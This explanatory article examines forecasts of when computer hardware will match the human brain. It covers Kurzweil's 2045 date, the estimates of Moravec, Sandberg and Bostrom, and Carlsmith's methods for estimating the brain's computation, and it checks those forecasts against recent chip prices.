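# When computer hardware will match the human brain: the 2045 forecasts and the effect of automated chip design

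## What does it mean for hardware to match the human brain?

For several decades, computer scientists and futurists have tried to predict when computer hardware will match the human brain. They estimate how much hardware would be enough to do what a brain does, then extend the past growth of computing forward until it reaches that estimate. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind. The most quoted date is 2045, which Kurzweil made famous.

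"Match" and "hardware" can each mean several things. Depending on the definitions used, the date when hardware matches the human brain may be decades away or already past.

### Neurons, synapses and transistors

Neurons are brain cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, treats the basic mechanism as settled science. A neuron keeps different concentrations of ions (charged atoms) inside and outside its membrane, which produces a voltage. When the voltage passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in and the voltage briefly spikes. The spike travels down a long fibre, the axon, to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the next neuron's voltage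 up or down. The size of that push is the synapse's weight. Weights change with the history of activity in both neurons, and much of learning consists of these changes.

Scientists usually say the human brain has 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced this figure to the brains of four men and calculated that, with so few brains, the average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second team used the same counting method on the brains of five elderly women, and its data give 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Synapses are even harder to count. Most estimates are 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) in the whole brain.

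Computer chips contain transistors, electronic switches wired into circuits that do arithmetic. The usual measure of a machine's speed at arithmetic is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is written in a form of scientific notation, as a string of digits multiplied by a power of a fixed base, and one operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two of these numbers. AI programs run mostly on accelerators, such as graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPU, which do a great many of these operations at once.

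A FLOP/s figure means little unless we know how many bits (zeros and ones) the machine uses for each number. Scientific computing normally uses 64 bits, while AI often needs only 8 or even 4. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes an American machine, Lux, with just over 4,000 accelerators. Lux reaches 317 petaFLOP/s (3.17 × 10¹⁷) on 64-bit numbers and 20 exaFLOP/s (2 × 10¹⁹) on 8-bit numbers, about 63 times as much from the same chips. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be precise enough to represent the effect of a spike at a synapse, so a comparison that uses 64-bit speeds probably understates the machine's speed relative to the brain.

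### Moore's law and price-performance

A forecast also needs a rate of growth. The most famous one comes from Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) considers how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the chip and its package over more of them, but it also raises the share of chips that are defective, so at any given time there is a number that minimizes the cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. He had little evidence for this forecast. The Computer History Museum's *1965* mentions a line through five points.

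Ten years later the growth had continued, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke it down into its causes. Since 1959 the largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had made components about 32 times denser. Together these explain a factor of 640 out of a roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer devices and circuits that wasted less of the chip's surface. Moore thought such improvements could add at most another factor of four, so he suggested that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. Today "Moore's law" usually means this two-year version.

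Both versions concern the number of components on a chip, which does not determine how fast a computer runs or how much its arithmetic costs. Forecasting when a brain's worth of computing will become affordable requires a different trend, price-performance, which is the computing speed that a dollar buys. *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, estimated that the price of computing fell tenfold every four years over the long run, but more recently fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Price-performance therefore doubles about every 1.2 years at the long-run rate and every 3 to 5 years at the recent rate, a difference that can move a forecast by decades.

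### Measures on which hardware might match

Most forecasters compare **operations per second**. But neurons do not perform floating-point operations, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* describes the conversion as "at least not trivial" and possibly a mismeasurement. Carlsmith instead asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a machine to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, regardless of how either works internally. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge available for study is made of steel. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough without learning the smallest number that would do, and the number of bricks "equivalent" to the steel bridge is unclear until someone explains what the equivalence is for. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough. The examples below use that figure,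 though it is uncertain by several powers of ten.

**Number of components** is a simpler comparison, in which hardware matches the brain when a machine has as many transistors as the brain has synapses. It requires no theory of what a synapse computes, but it therefore ignores how much more a synapse does than a transistor. A synapse holds a weight, adjusts it and passes on a graded signal, whereas a transistor in a digital circuit only switches.

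Estimates of the **memory** needed to match the brain can start from how much information one synapse holds. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) measured pairs of synapses in rat brain tissue that joined the same two cells and so shared the same history. From how closely the paired synapses agreed in size, it estimated that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that is roughly 60 to 600 terabytes. One of the accelerators in Lux has 288 gigabytes of memory, so storing these synaptic weights would take about 200 to 2,000 of them. Listing which neuron each synapse leads to would need several times more memory, because identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store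 the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights in his brain simulation and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

Internal communication may limit both chips and brains more tightly than arithmetic does. According to a review cited in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Levy and Calvert (2021) calculated that communication uses 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares brains and computers in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark of how many links a computer can follow each second while searching a very large network. For the brain, it multiplies the number of synapses by the average number of spikes each receives per second, which gives 18 to 640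 trillion TEPS. The best computer of 2014 managed 23 trillion, which was already within that range, near the bottom. The comparison assumes that following a link in the benchmark does the same work as sending a spike, and it leaves out all communication inside neurons.

The brain is far more **energy-efficient** than today's supercomputers. It runs on about 20 watts, according to *Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021). China's LineShine, the fastest machine in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, performs 2.198 exaFLOP/s on 64-bit numbers (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). It draws 42.22 megawatts (Tom's Hardware, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, 2026), as much as about two million brains. If the brain performs an estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, LineShine is about 2,000 times faster, but it delivers only about 10¹² FLOP/s for every 20 watts, a thousandth of the brain's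 estimated rate.

Estimates of the brain's efficiency differ greatly. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (Ma and Guo, 2026) uses a theoretical model to estimate that the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, stores up to 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes and reaches 79% of the maximum energy efficiency that physics allows. Levy and Calvert estimate that computation in a neuron is about 10⁸ times less efficient than the physical optimum. Ma and Guo's memory figure is also more than 10,000 times larger than the one implied by 4.7 bits per synapse. It seems best to treat their numbers as speculative.

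Finally, the definition can include **cost**. AI Impacts counts hardware as "human-level" when it performs as many computations as a brain and costs no more than one. It prices a brain at a wage of roughly $100 an hour. A computer's useful life is about three years, and three years of continuous work at that wage comes to $2.6 million, so the hardware can cost at most that much.

### Which machine?

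The forecaster must also choose which machine to compare with the brain: a single chip, the hardware a fixed budget can buy, or the world's largest computer. Carlsmith's examples from 2020 were an Nvidia V100 accelerator, which performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and cost about $1 billion. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Fugaku had about 400 times the computing power needed, and the V100 had about a tenth. Forecasters who agreed on that estimate could therefore still disagree about whether hardware had matched the brain.

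"The largest computer" is now ambiguous, because the biggest collections of AI chips do not appear in the TOP500. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites figures from the research organisation Epoch AI that put the combined computing power of the two largest AI data centres at about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 accelerators. Lux ranks 14th in the TOP500 with about 4,000 accelerators. Whether a data centre counts as one computer depends on whether its chips can exchange data fast enough to work on one problem together.

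### How to calculate a crossing date

Once the forecaster has settled on a measure and a machine, the calculation is short. Let R be the brain estimate, C the present capacity of the machine, and D the doubling time of that capacity in years. After t years the capacity is C × 2^(t/D). It equals R when

crossing date = today + D × log₂(R/C)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed for C to reach R. If R is a thousand times C and hardware capacity doubles every two years, the gap closes in about 20 years, because ten doublings multiply capacity by 1,024. If C is already larger than R, the logarithm is negative and the crossing date is in the past.

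| Gap (R/C) | Doublings needed | Years if D = 1 | Years if D = 2 | Years if D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

A tenfold error in R or C moves the date by 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years with a two-year doubling time, whatever the size of the gap. The forecasts are therefore less sensitive to errors than one might expect, given how little anyone knows about the brain. The disagreement over whether it has 61 billion or 99 billion neurons, for example, moves the date by less than one doubling. But Carlsmith finds brain estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, and the ends of that range are 13 doublings apart, or almost 27 years at the two-year rate. Measuring Lux's speed with 8-bit instead of 64-bit numbers moves the date by six doublings.

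An error in D changes the whole wait in proportion, so it matters most when the gap is wide. In 2017, AI Impacts used its lowest and highest figures for the brain and for the price of computing to calculate a crossing date between 14 years in the past and 41 years in the future. Both ends of that range assume that price-performance improves by 16% a year, the slowest rate the group considered. At its fastest rate, 78% a year, the same figures give a range from about 3 years in the past to 11 years in the future. The formula also assumes that D stays constant, but Moore had to revise his own doubling time after ten years.

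### Hardware without software

A crossing date is the date when a machine could run a program that does what a brain does, if somebody had written or trained one. Carlsmith attaches this condition to all his estimates and adds that the right software "may be very hard to create". Moravec and Kurzweil accepted the point and gave separate arguments that the software would be developed. Training an AI system also takes far more computing than running it, so hardware that can run such a program may not be powerful enough to train it.

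The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows how far software can lag behind hardware. It has only 302 neurons, which any modern computer can easily represent, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. But as of Carlsmith's 2020 report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations.

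## Where does the year 2045 come from?

The date comes from Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. By "the Singularity" he meant a time when machines redesign themselves so quickly that unenhanced people can no longer follow. In *A singularity q + a*, a question-and-answer summary of the book, Kurzweil (2005) set the date at 2045 and predicted that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

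He expected computers to match a single brain much earlier. He thought $1,000 would buy enough hardware by around 2020 and that the software would exist by the end of the 2020s.

### Kurzweil's calculation

Kurzweil counted hardware in calculations per second, which for this purpose are roughly the same as FLOP/s. He took 10¹⁶ to be enough for one brain, a rounded-up figure that he based on computer models of small brain regions. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the rest of the argument from the book, and with the multiplications filled in it goes like this:

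1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world spent more than $100 billion a year on computing in 2005 and will spend $1 trillion a year by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion purchases of $1,000.
3. The world therefore adds 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second of new hardware each year in the early 2030s.
4. Ten billion people with 10¹⁶ each also come to 10²⁶. One year's new hardware now equals all living human brains.
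5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a trillion dollars buys 10³⁵. One year's new hardware now equals a billion humanities.

Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the Singularity because he expected computing capacity to be a billion times humanity's by then. He expected it to equal humanity's in the early 2030s, but he thought that would not change human capability profoundly enough to count as the Singularity.

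In the fifth step, the computing power that $1,000 buys rises from 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s. That is 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. Kurzweil also gave a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰ for $1,000, assuming that buyers would use specialised chips and borrow idle computers over the internet. Reaching 10²⁶ from there would still take 20 doublings, one every eight months. Yet in his questions and answers Kurzweil gave the doubling time as about a year, or a factor of a billion in thirty years. At that rate $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in the 2050s or 2060s. The year 2045 follows only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, as Kurzweil argued it would because each generation of technology helps engineers build the next.

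*The Singularity Is Near* does not explain why the threshold should be a billion. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay for the book's twentieth anniversary, asks why Kurzweil did not choose a million or a trillion. The choice hardly affects the date on his steep curve, where a factor of a thousand takes only four to six years. A million would give a date around 2040, and a trillion one around 2050. AI Impacts raises the harder question of why it would not already be disruptive if machines added a second humanity's worth of computing every year in the early 2030s. The group accepts that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something drastic should have happened.

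AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares the brains alive at one time with the hardware made in one year, when he should have counted all the hardware in use. If production doubles every year and nothing wears out, the total in use is about twice the latest year's output, so correcting the error moves the date by only a year.

The figure of 10³⁵ has some independent support. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, who estimated the total capacity of the world's computers in 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007. Capacity grew 42-fold in the first interval, 81-fold in the second and 130-fold in the third. If growth kept accelerating in the same way, the world would be adding about 10³⁵ calculations per second of capacity each year by the mid-2040s. But this projects 38 years ahead from 21 years of data, and *Halfway to the Singularity* treats the extrapolation as doubtful.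 World capacity also grows when people buy more computers, whereas Kurzweil holds spending at a trillion dollars in his last step and attributes the whole increase to falling prices.

### The dates of Moravec, Sandberg and Bostrom

Other forecasters of the period were dating something more modest, the hardware for one brain at a given price.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of that. Moravec thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to do what any person can do, so he asked when hardware equivalent to a brain would cost about $1,000. The computing available for a given price had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months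 in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. From this trend he concluded that suitable machines would appear in the 2020s.

His answer allowed for some slowdown. He put the computers available to AI programs in 1998 at about 500 MIPS, which is 18 doublings short of his target. Computers would reach the target in about 2016 if their speed doubled every 12 months, and in about 2024 if it doubled every 18 months.

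Ten years later, Moravec predicted a longer wait in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008). Home computers had reached 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of what he thought a brain required. He expected the gap to close in "about 20 or 30 years", between 2028 and 2038, and expected a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040. In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Grace (2015) guessed that he lengthened his forecast because he believed costs had fallen more slowly since 1990, though she knew of no evidence that they had.

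Another possible explanation is that Moravec reused the phrase "two or three decades" from an earlier essay. That essay compared the brain with the personal computers of 1999 and put the gap at a millionfold, or 20 doublings, which would take 20 to 30 years at 12 to 18 months each. By 2008 the gap had shrunk to ten-thousandfold, or 13 doublings. At the rate of one doubling a year that he reported for the 1990s, closing it would take only 13 years, but he still wrote "two or three decades".

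Grace also disagrees with Moravec about how much the hardware should cost. She values a brain by the wages it earns. At $50 an hour, that comes to about $1 million, so Moravec's limit of $1,000 is far too strict. Raising the limit to $1 million brings his date forward by a little over a decade.

In 2008, the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked when $1 million would buy hardware able to run a whole brain emulation, a simulation built from a detailed scan of a particular brain. The answer depends on how much detail the simulation needs. Grace reports that participants in their workshop considered three levels of detail most plausible, with requirements ranging from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of simplified spiking neurons to 10²⁵ FLOP/s for one that also tracks the chemistry inside each part of each cell.

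Sandberg and Bostrom considered two price trends. The price of a given amount of computing power had fallen tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. The supercomputer trend gave 2019 for the simplest of the three levels, 2033 for the middle one and 2044 for the most detailed. The ordinary-computer trend gave 2042, 2068 and 2087. A billion-dollar budget would bring these dates forward by 11 years on the first trend and 19 years on the second.

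| Forecast | Hardware for one brain | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions per second | $1,000 | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ calculations per second | $1,000 | around 2020 |
| Moravec, 2008 | 10¹⁴ instructions per second | a home computer | 2028–2038 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, supercomputer trend | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s | $1 million | 2019–2044 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, ordinary-computer trend | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s | $1 million | 2042–2087 |

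Two of Sandberg and Bostrom's dates, 2042 and 2044, are close to Kurzweil's 2045, but this looks like a coincidence. The 2042 date combines the least demanding of their three simulations with the slow trend, and the 2044 date combines the most demanding one with the fast trend. Both dates are for simulating a single brain.

### How the price line has held up

Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers has held up well. He expected them to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2010, and by 2020 Japan's Fugaku was about 40 times faster than that. But supercomputers also get faster because governments spend more on them. His 2045 date depends on how much computing power $1,000 buys, and his forecasts for that have been less accurate.

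According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2023, but Kurzweil's own data show roughly a hundredth of that. His series ends with a Google accelerator, the TPU v5e. In a talk, he said a Google computer performed 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. The prices and speeds of individual chips compared in *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, show a similar shortfall.

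| Chip | Number format | Price | Operations per second for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8-bit | $1,600 | 5.2 × 10¹³ |
| Nvidia H100 | 16-bit | $30,603 | 6.5 × 10¹³ |
| Google TPU v5e | 8-bit | $4,730 (estimated from rental rates) | 8.3 × 10¹³ |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit | $30,603 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |

These chips fall short of 10¹⁶ by factors of about 80 to 190, so the claim holds up. The comparison also favors Kurzweil, because it uses theoretical peak speeds and low-precision number formats.

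The size of the shortfall depends on which of his two lines is used. His chart for ordinary computers reached 10¹⁶ in 2025, and he brought the date forward to 2020 by assuming specialised chips and borrowed computers. On the slower line, $1,000 should have bought about 2 × 10¹⁵ in 2023, 15 to 40 times what the chips in the table delivered. On the faster line, with yearly doubling after 2020, it should have bought about 8 × 10¹⁶, at least 600 times what they delivered. The faster line is the fairer test because these chips are themselves specialised for this kind of arithmetic.

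The cause is a slower doubling time. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil calculates that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months, which matches the figure he gives elsewhere in the book. Doubling every year would have multiplied the amount by about 260,000. Kurzweil nevertheless concludes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

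His original milestones can be recalculated from the 2023 figure of 1.3 × 10¹⁴ and a constant doubling time of 16 months.

| What $1,000 buys (calculations per second) | Kurzweil's date in 2005 | Date at the 16-month rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶, one brain | around 2020 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁷, the level at which a year's new hardware equals humanity | early 2030s | 2036 |
| 10²⁶, the level at which it equals a billion humanities | mid-2040s | 2076 |

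The early milestones slip by about a decade or less, but the last slips by about three decades because it alone depended on growth speeding up. In 2045, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁹ calculations per second. A trillion dollars would buy about a hundred times the computing power of all human brains, using Kurzweil's estimate for one brain. *Halfway to the Singularity* describes even 10¹⁹ as the most optimistic outcome and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ as much more likely.

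Its pessimism has some basis. AI Impacts found that, in recent prices, computing per dollar doubled every 3.7 years for hardware near the top of the range. At that slower rate, $1,000 would not buy one brain's worth of computing until about 2046. Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each side measures. Kurzweil tracks the best machine of each period, and his series now ends with a chip built for low-precision AI arithmetic.

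Moravec's original forecast has fared better than Kurzweil's. Grace converts his 10¹⁴ instructions per second into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and every chip in the table above offers more than that for $1,000. By his own estimate of the brain's computing power, the hardware therefore arrived in the 2020s, as he predicted in 1998, and his 2008 revision was too cautious. In 2015 Grace had already found that real prices were within about a factor of three of the trend he had projected. She calculated that hardware matching his estimate of the brain cost about $3 an hour to run. Moravec and Kurzweil predicted similar dates even though their estimates of the brain's computing power differed a hundredfold, which is about the factor by which hardware in 2023 fell short of Kurzweil's forecast.

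Sandberg and Bostrom's earliest date, 2019, was too early. It was based on the supercomputer trend and assumed a simplified spiking network. A million dollars' worth of H100s at the 2023 price performs about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, about an eighth of what that network needs. Their date of 2042, based on the slower trend, now looks too late.

Kurzweil's other predictions have also tended to be late. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, volunteers from LessWrong checked 172 claims he made in 1999 about the following ten years and judged 42% true and 46% false. Of 105 claims about 2019, they judged 24% true and 67% false. Many of the predictions that had failed by 2009 had come true by 2020.

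### What Kurzweil now means by 2045

Kurzweil has kept the year 2045 but changed what he expects to happen in it. In 2005 he compared one year's output of machines with all of humanity. By 2011 he was describing a billionfold expansion in the intelligence of the whole human-machine civilization, according to IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011). In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he defines the singularity as humans multiplying their "effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. He then lowered the multiple in the 2024 book, where he expects people to connect their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s and to extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". The Romanian news agency Mediafax quotes a similar figure, a millionfold, from his interview with The Guardian.

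The sequel also keeps 2029 as the year in which an AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, by conversing in text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. *Halfway to the Singularity* criticises the new book because it still centres on the growth of price-performance but "refrains from making quantified predictions". That is slightly unfair, since "many millions-fold" is a quantity, though a much less demanding one than the earlier prediction of a billion humanities. If one brain needs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a millionfold extension of one mind needs 10²², which at the 16-month rate would cost about $1 million per person in 2045.

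Popular accounts simplified the claim about 2045. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future*, a digest of a magazine profile of Kurzweil, said the human species might be obsolete by 2045. HowStuffWorks' *The Singularity by 2045, Plus 6 Other Ray Kurzweil Predictions* presents it as the year when AI becomes smarter than people. The Futurism article quotes Kurzweil's definition, then describes the Singularity as the point when technology leads to machines smarter than human beings. Without the billionfold multiple, 2045 reads like the date when machines catch up with the brain, which Kurzweil expected the hardware to do 25 years earlier.

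## How much computation does the brain do?

The brain estimates behind these forecasts range from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁵ operations per second, a factor of a hundred billion. The lower figure is Moravec's, and the higher is for the most detailed of the three simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop favoured. Neuroscientists cannot settle the question by measurement because they can record only a limited number of neurons at once, cannot record from all the synapses of even one neuron, and do not know what task a given circuit performs in most of the brain.

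Forecasters have therefore estimated the brain's computation from what they can count or imitate. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) summarises four methods, which Carlsmith discussed with more than 30 experts. The first counts the signals between neurons. The second scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate. The third derives an upper limit from the brain's energy use, and the fourth starts from the amount of communication between its cells.

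### Counting signals between neurons

The most common way to estimate the brain's computation is to multiply the number of synapses by the number of spikes each one receives per second and by the number of operations a computer needs to reproduce the effect of one spike. This method ignores most of what happens inside a cell. The justification is that a process inside a neuron can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest.

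| Input | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| Product (FLOP/s) | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The average spike rate is lower than many earlier forecasters assumed. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used a rate near that. But each spike uses energy, and Carlsmith reports that Lennie (2003) calculated from the energy supply that neurons in the cortex fire about 0.16 times a second on average. A rate of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but they may over-represent the most active cells. If the true average were 10 spikes a second, the high end would rise to 10¹⁸.

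The number of operations per spike accounts for half of the spread in the estimates, measured in powers of ten. The low end assumes that a spike only adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one operation. In reality, the channels that a spike opens close gradually, so its effect on the voltage changes over time. Sarpeshkar (2010) budgets 40 operations to model this change. Carlsmith rounds up to 100 to allow for other complications, such as the randomness with which synapses release their chemicals.

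A computer must also work out when each neuron fires. This might seem a minor cost, since the brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses. But a simulated synapse needs attention only when a spike arrives, once a second or less, whereas most simulations update each neuron's state hundreds or thousands of times a second. The cost depends on the model of the neuron:

| Model of the neuron | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
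|---|---|---|---|
| The unit in many artificial neural networks, which adds its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero | 1 | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the flow of ions through the membrane | 120 | 10,000 | 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith considers Izhikevich's model a decent default and the Hodgkin–Huxley model more than the task requires. Simple models have had some success at predicting when real neurons fire. One predicted about 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal neuron (the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex) and 82% of an interneuron's when given the same random electric current as the living cells. However, such experiments usually inject the current directly into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the branches where synapses normally deliver their signals.

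Learning requires additional computation, and Carlsmith counts it among his largest uncertainties. A standard rule for strengthening and weakening synapses takes perhaps three to five operations per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains most AI systems, takes about twice as much computation as running the same network without learning. He allows up to 100 operations per spike, so learning stays within the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

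Brains also signal in ways that the three-number product leaves out. Neurons release molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the tissue and affect whole groups of cells. Non-neuronal cells called glia also respond to activity at synapses. Carlsmith guesses that these signals add little to the total because they are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes. A neuron may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide, and by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses 3% as much energy as a neuron.

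Many people have used this method, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they share its assumptions. Published estimates range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and they differ mainly in the synapse counts and spike rates they use. Kurzweil used the same kind of calculation to reach a higher estimate of 10¹⁹ calculations per second, which he offered as an upper bound for simulating a particular person's mind. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022) gives the two factors in that estimate as 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second and 1,000 calculations per event. Kurzweil reached 10¹⁶ events by assuming that each of 10¹⁴ connections acts every five milliseconds, or 200 times a second. With Carlsmith's spike rates, the same calculation gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ calculations per second.

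Counting only arriving spikes affects the estimate more than any single input does. If a simulation had to update every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, one operation per update would require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith sees no need to update a synapse when nothing there is changing, but some experts include these updates in their estimates by default.

The method can also overestimate, as Carlsmith shows by applying it to a chip. An Nvidia V100 accelerator has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ clock cycles a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The V100 actually performs about 10¹⁴, 200,000 times less. Counting synapses could exaggerate the brain's computing power in the same way if many neurons do one job together. Recordings give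 some reason to suspect this, because about ten variables can describe most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons.

### How much can one neuron compute?

The low estimates assume that a neuron adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. But neurons receive most of their inputs on branches called dendrites, which also process the signals they carry. Inputs that arrive close together on a branch can amplify one another, and dendrites can produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies.

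Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) tried to measure this complexity by asking how large an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron. They fed random signals to the synapses of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron in the cortex, then trained networks of various sizes to predict the model's firing and voltage at each millisecond. Good predictions required a network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer, which accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. When the researchers removed the currents through NMDA receptors, one type of channel, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The difficulty therefore came largely from these receptors, whose effect depends on the voltage around them.

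Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps for each simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Simulating each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons with one such network would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of the range he gets by counting signals. This is the strongest single piece of evidence in his report for a high brain estimate.

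The figure is an upper bound on the computation imitation requires, however, and the researchers expected that smaller networks could do the job. Their tests show how far the required computation can fall, since the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the cell model it imitated. Carlsmith very loosely estimates that running that cell model for a whole brain would take 10²⁴ FLOP/s. The network also had to reproduce exact voltages and spike times, and the brain may not depend on that much precision. Since the network imitated another computer model, it could also have reproduced details that are wrong or irrelevant in living cells.

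A system that is hard to predict need not be a powerful computer. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but cannot do a supercomputer's work. To distinguish between the two, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a living neuron a task their network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the high estimates, but Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

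Dario Amodei, then also an adviser to the project, offered another reply based on the shape of the neuron. He suggested that most dendritic computation amounts to adding up the inputs on a branch and applying a nonlinear function to the sum. If an addition takes one operation and a nonlinear function takes ten, a neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 operations without dendritic computation. With ten branches of 100 inputs each, every branch needs 110 operations and combining the branches at the cell body takes another 20, for a total of 1,120. The dendrites cannot compute more of these sums than there are inputs, so the total rises at most about elevenfold.

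This argument is weaker than it looks because it compares the two neurons at a single update. Carlsmith's estimate counts computation at synapses only when spikes arrive. If a computer had to recalculate every branch each millisecond, 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could raise his total by a similar factor.

Biologists have also found complicated cell machinery that carries out a simple function. Locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions. Processes in its dendrites and cell body appear to compute logarithms, a sum and a product, which a computer can do in a few operations. In the stomach of crabs and related animals, about 30 neurons generate a rhythm that drives the muscles, and simulations with very different cell properties produce nearly the same rhythm. But researchers may have understood these circuits because they are simple, so they are weaker evidence about the cortex.

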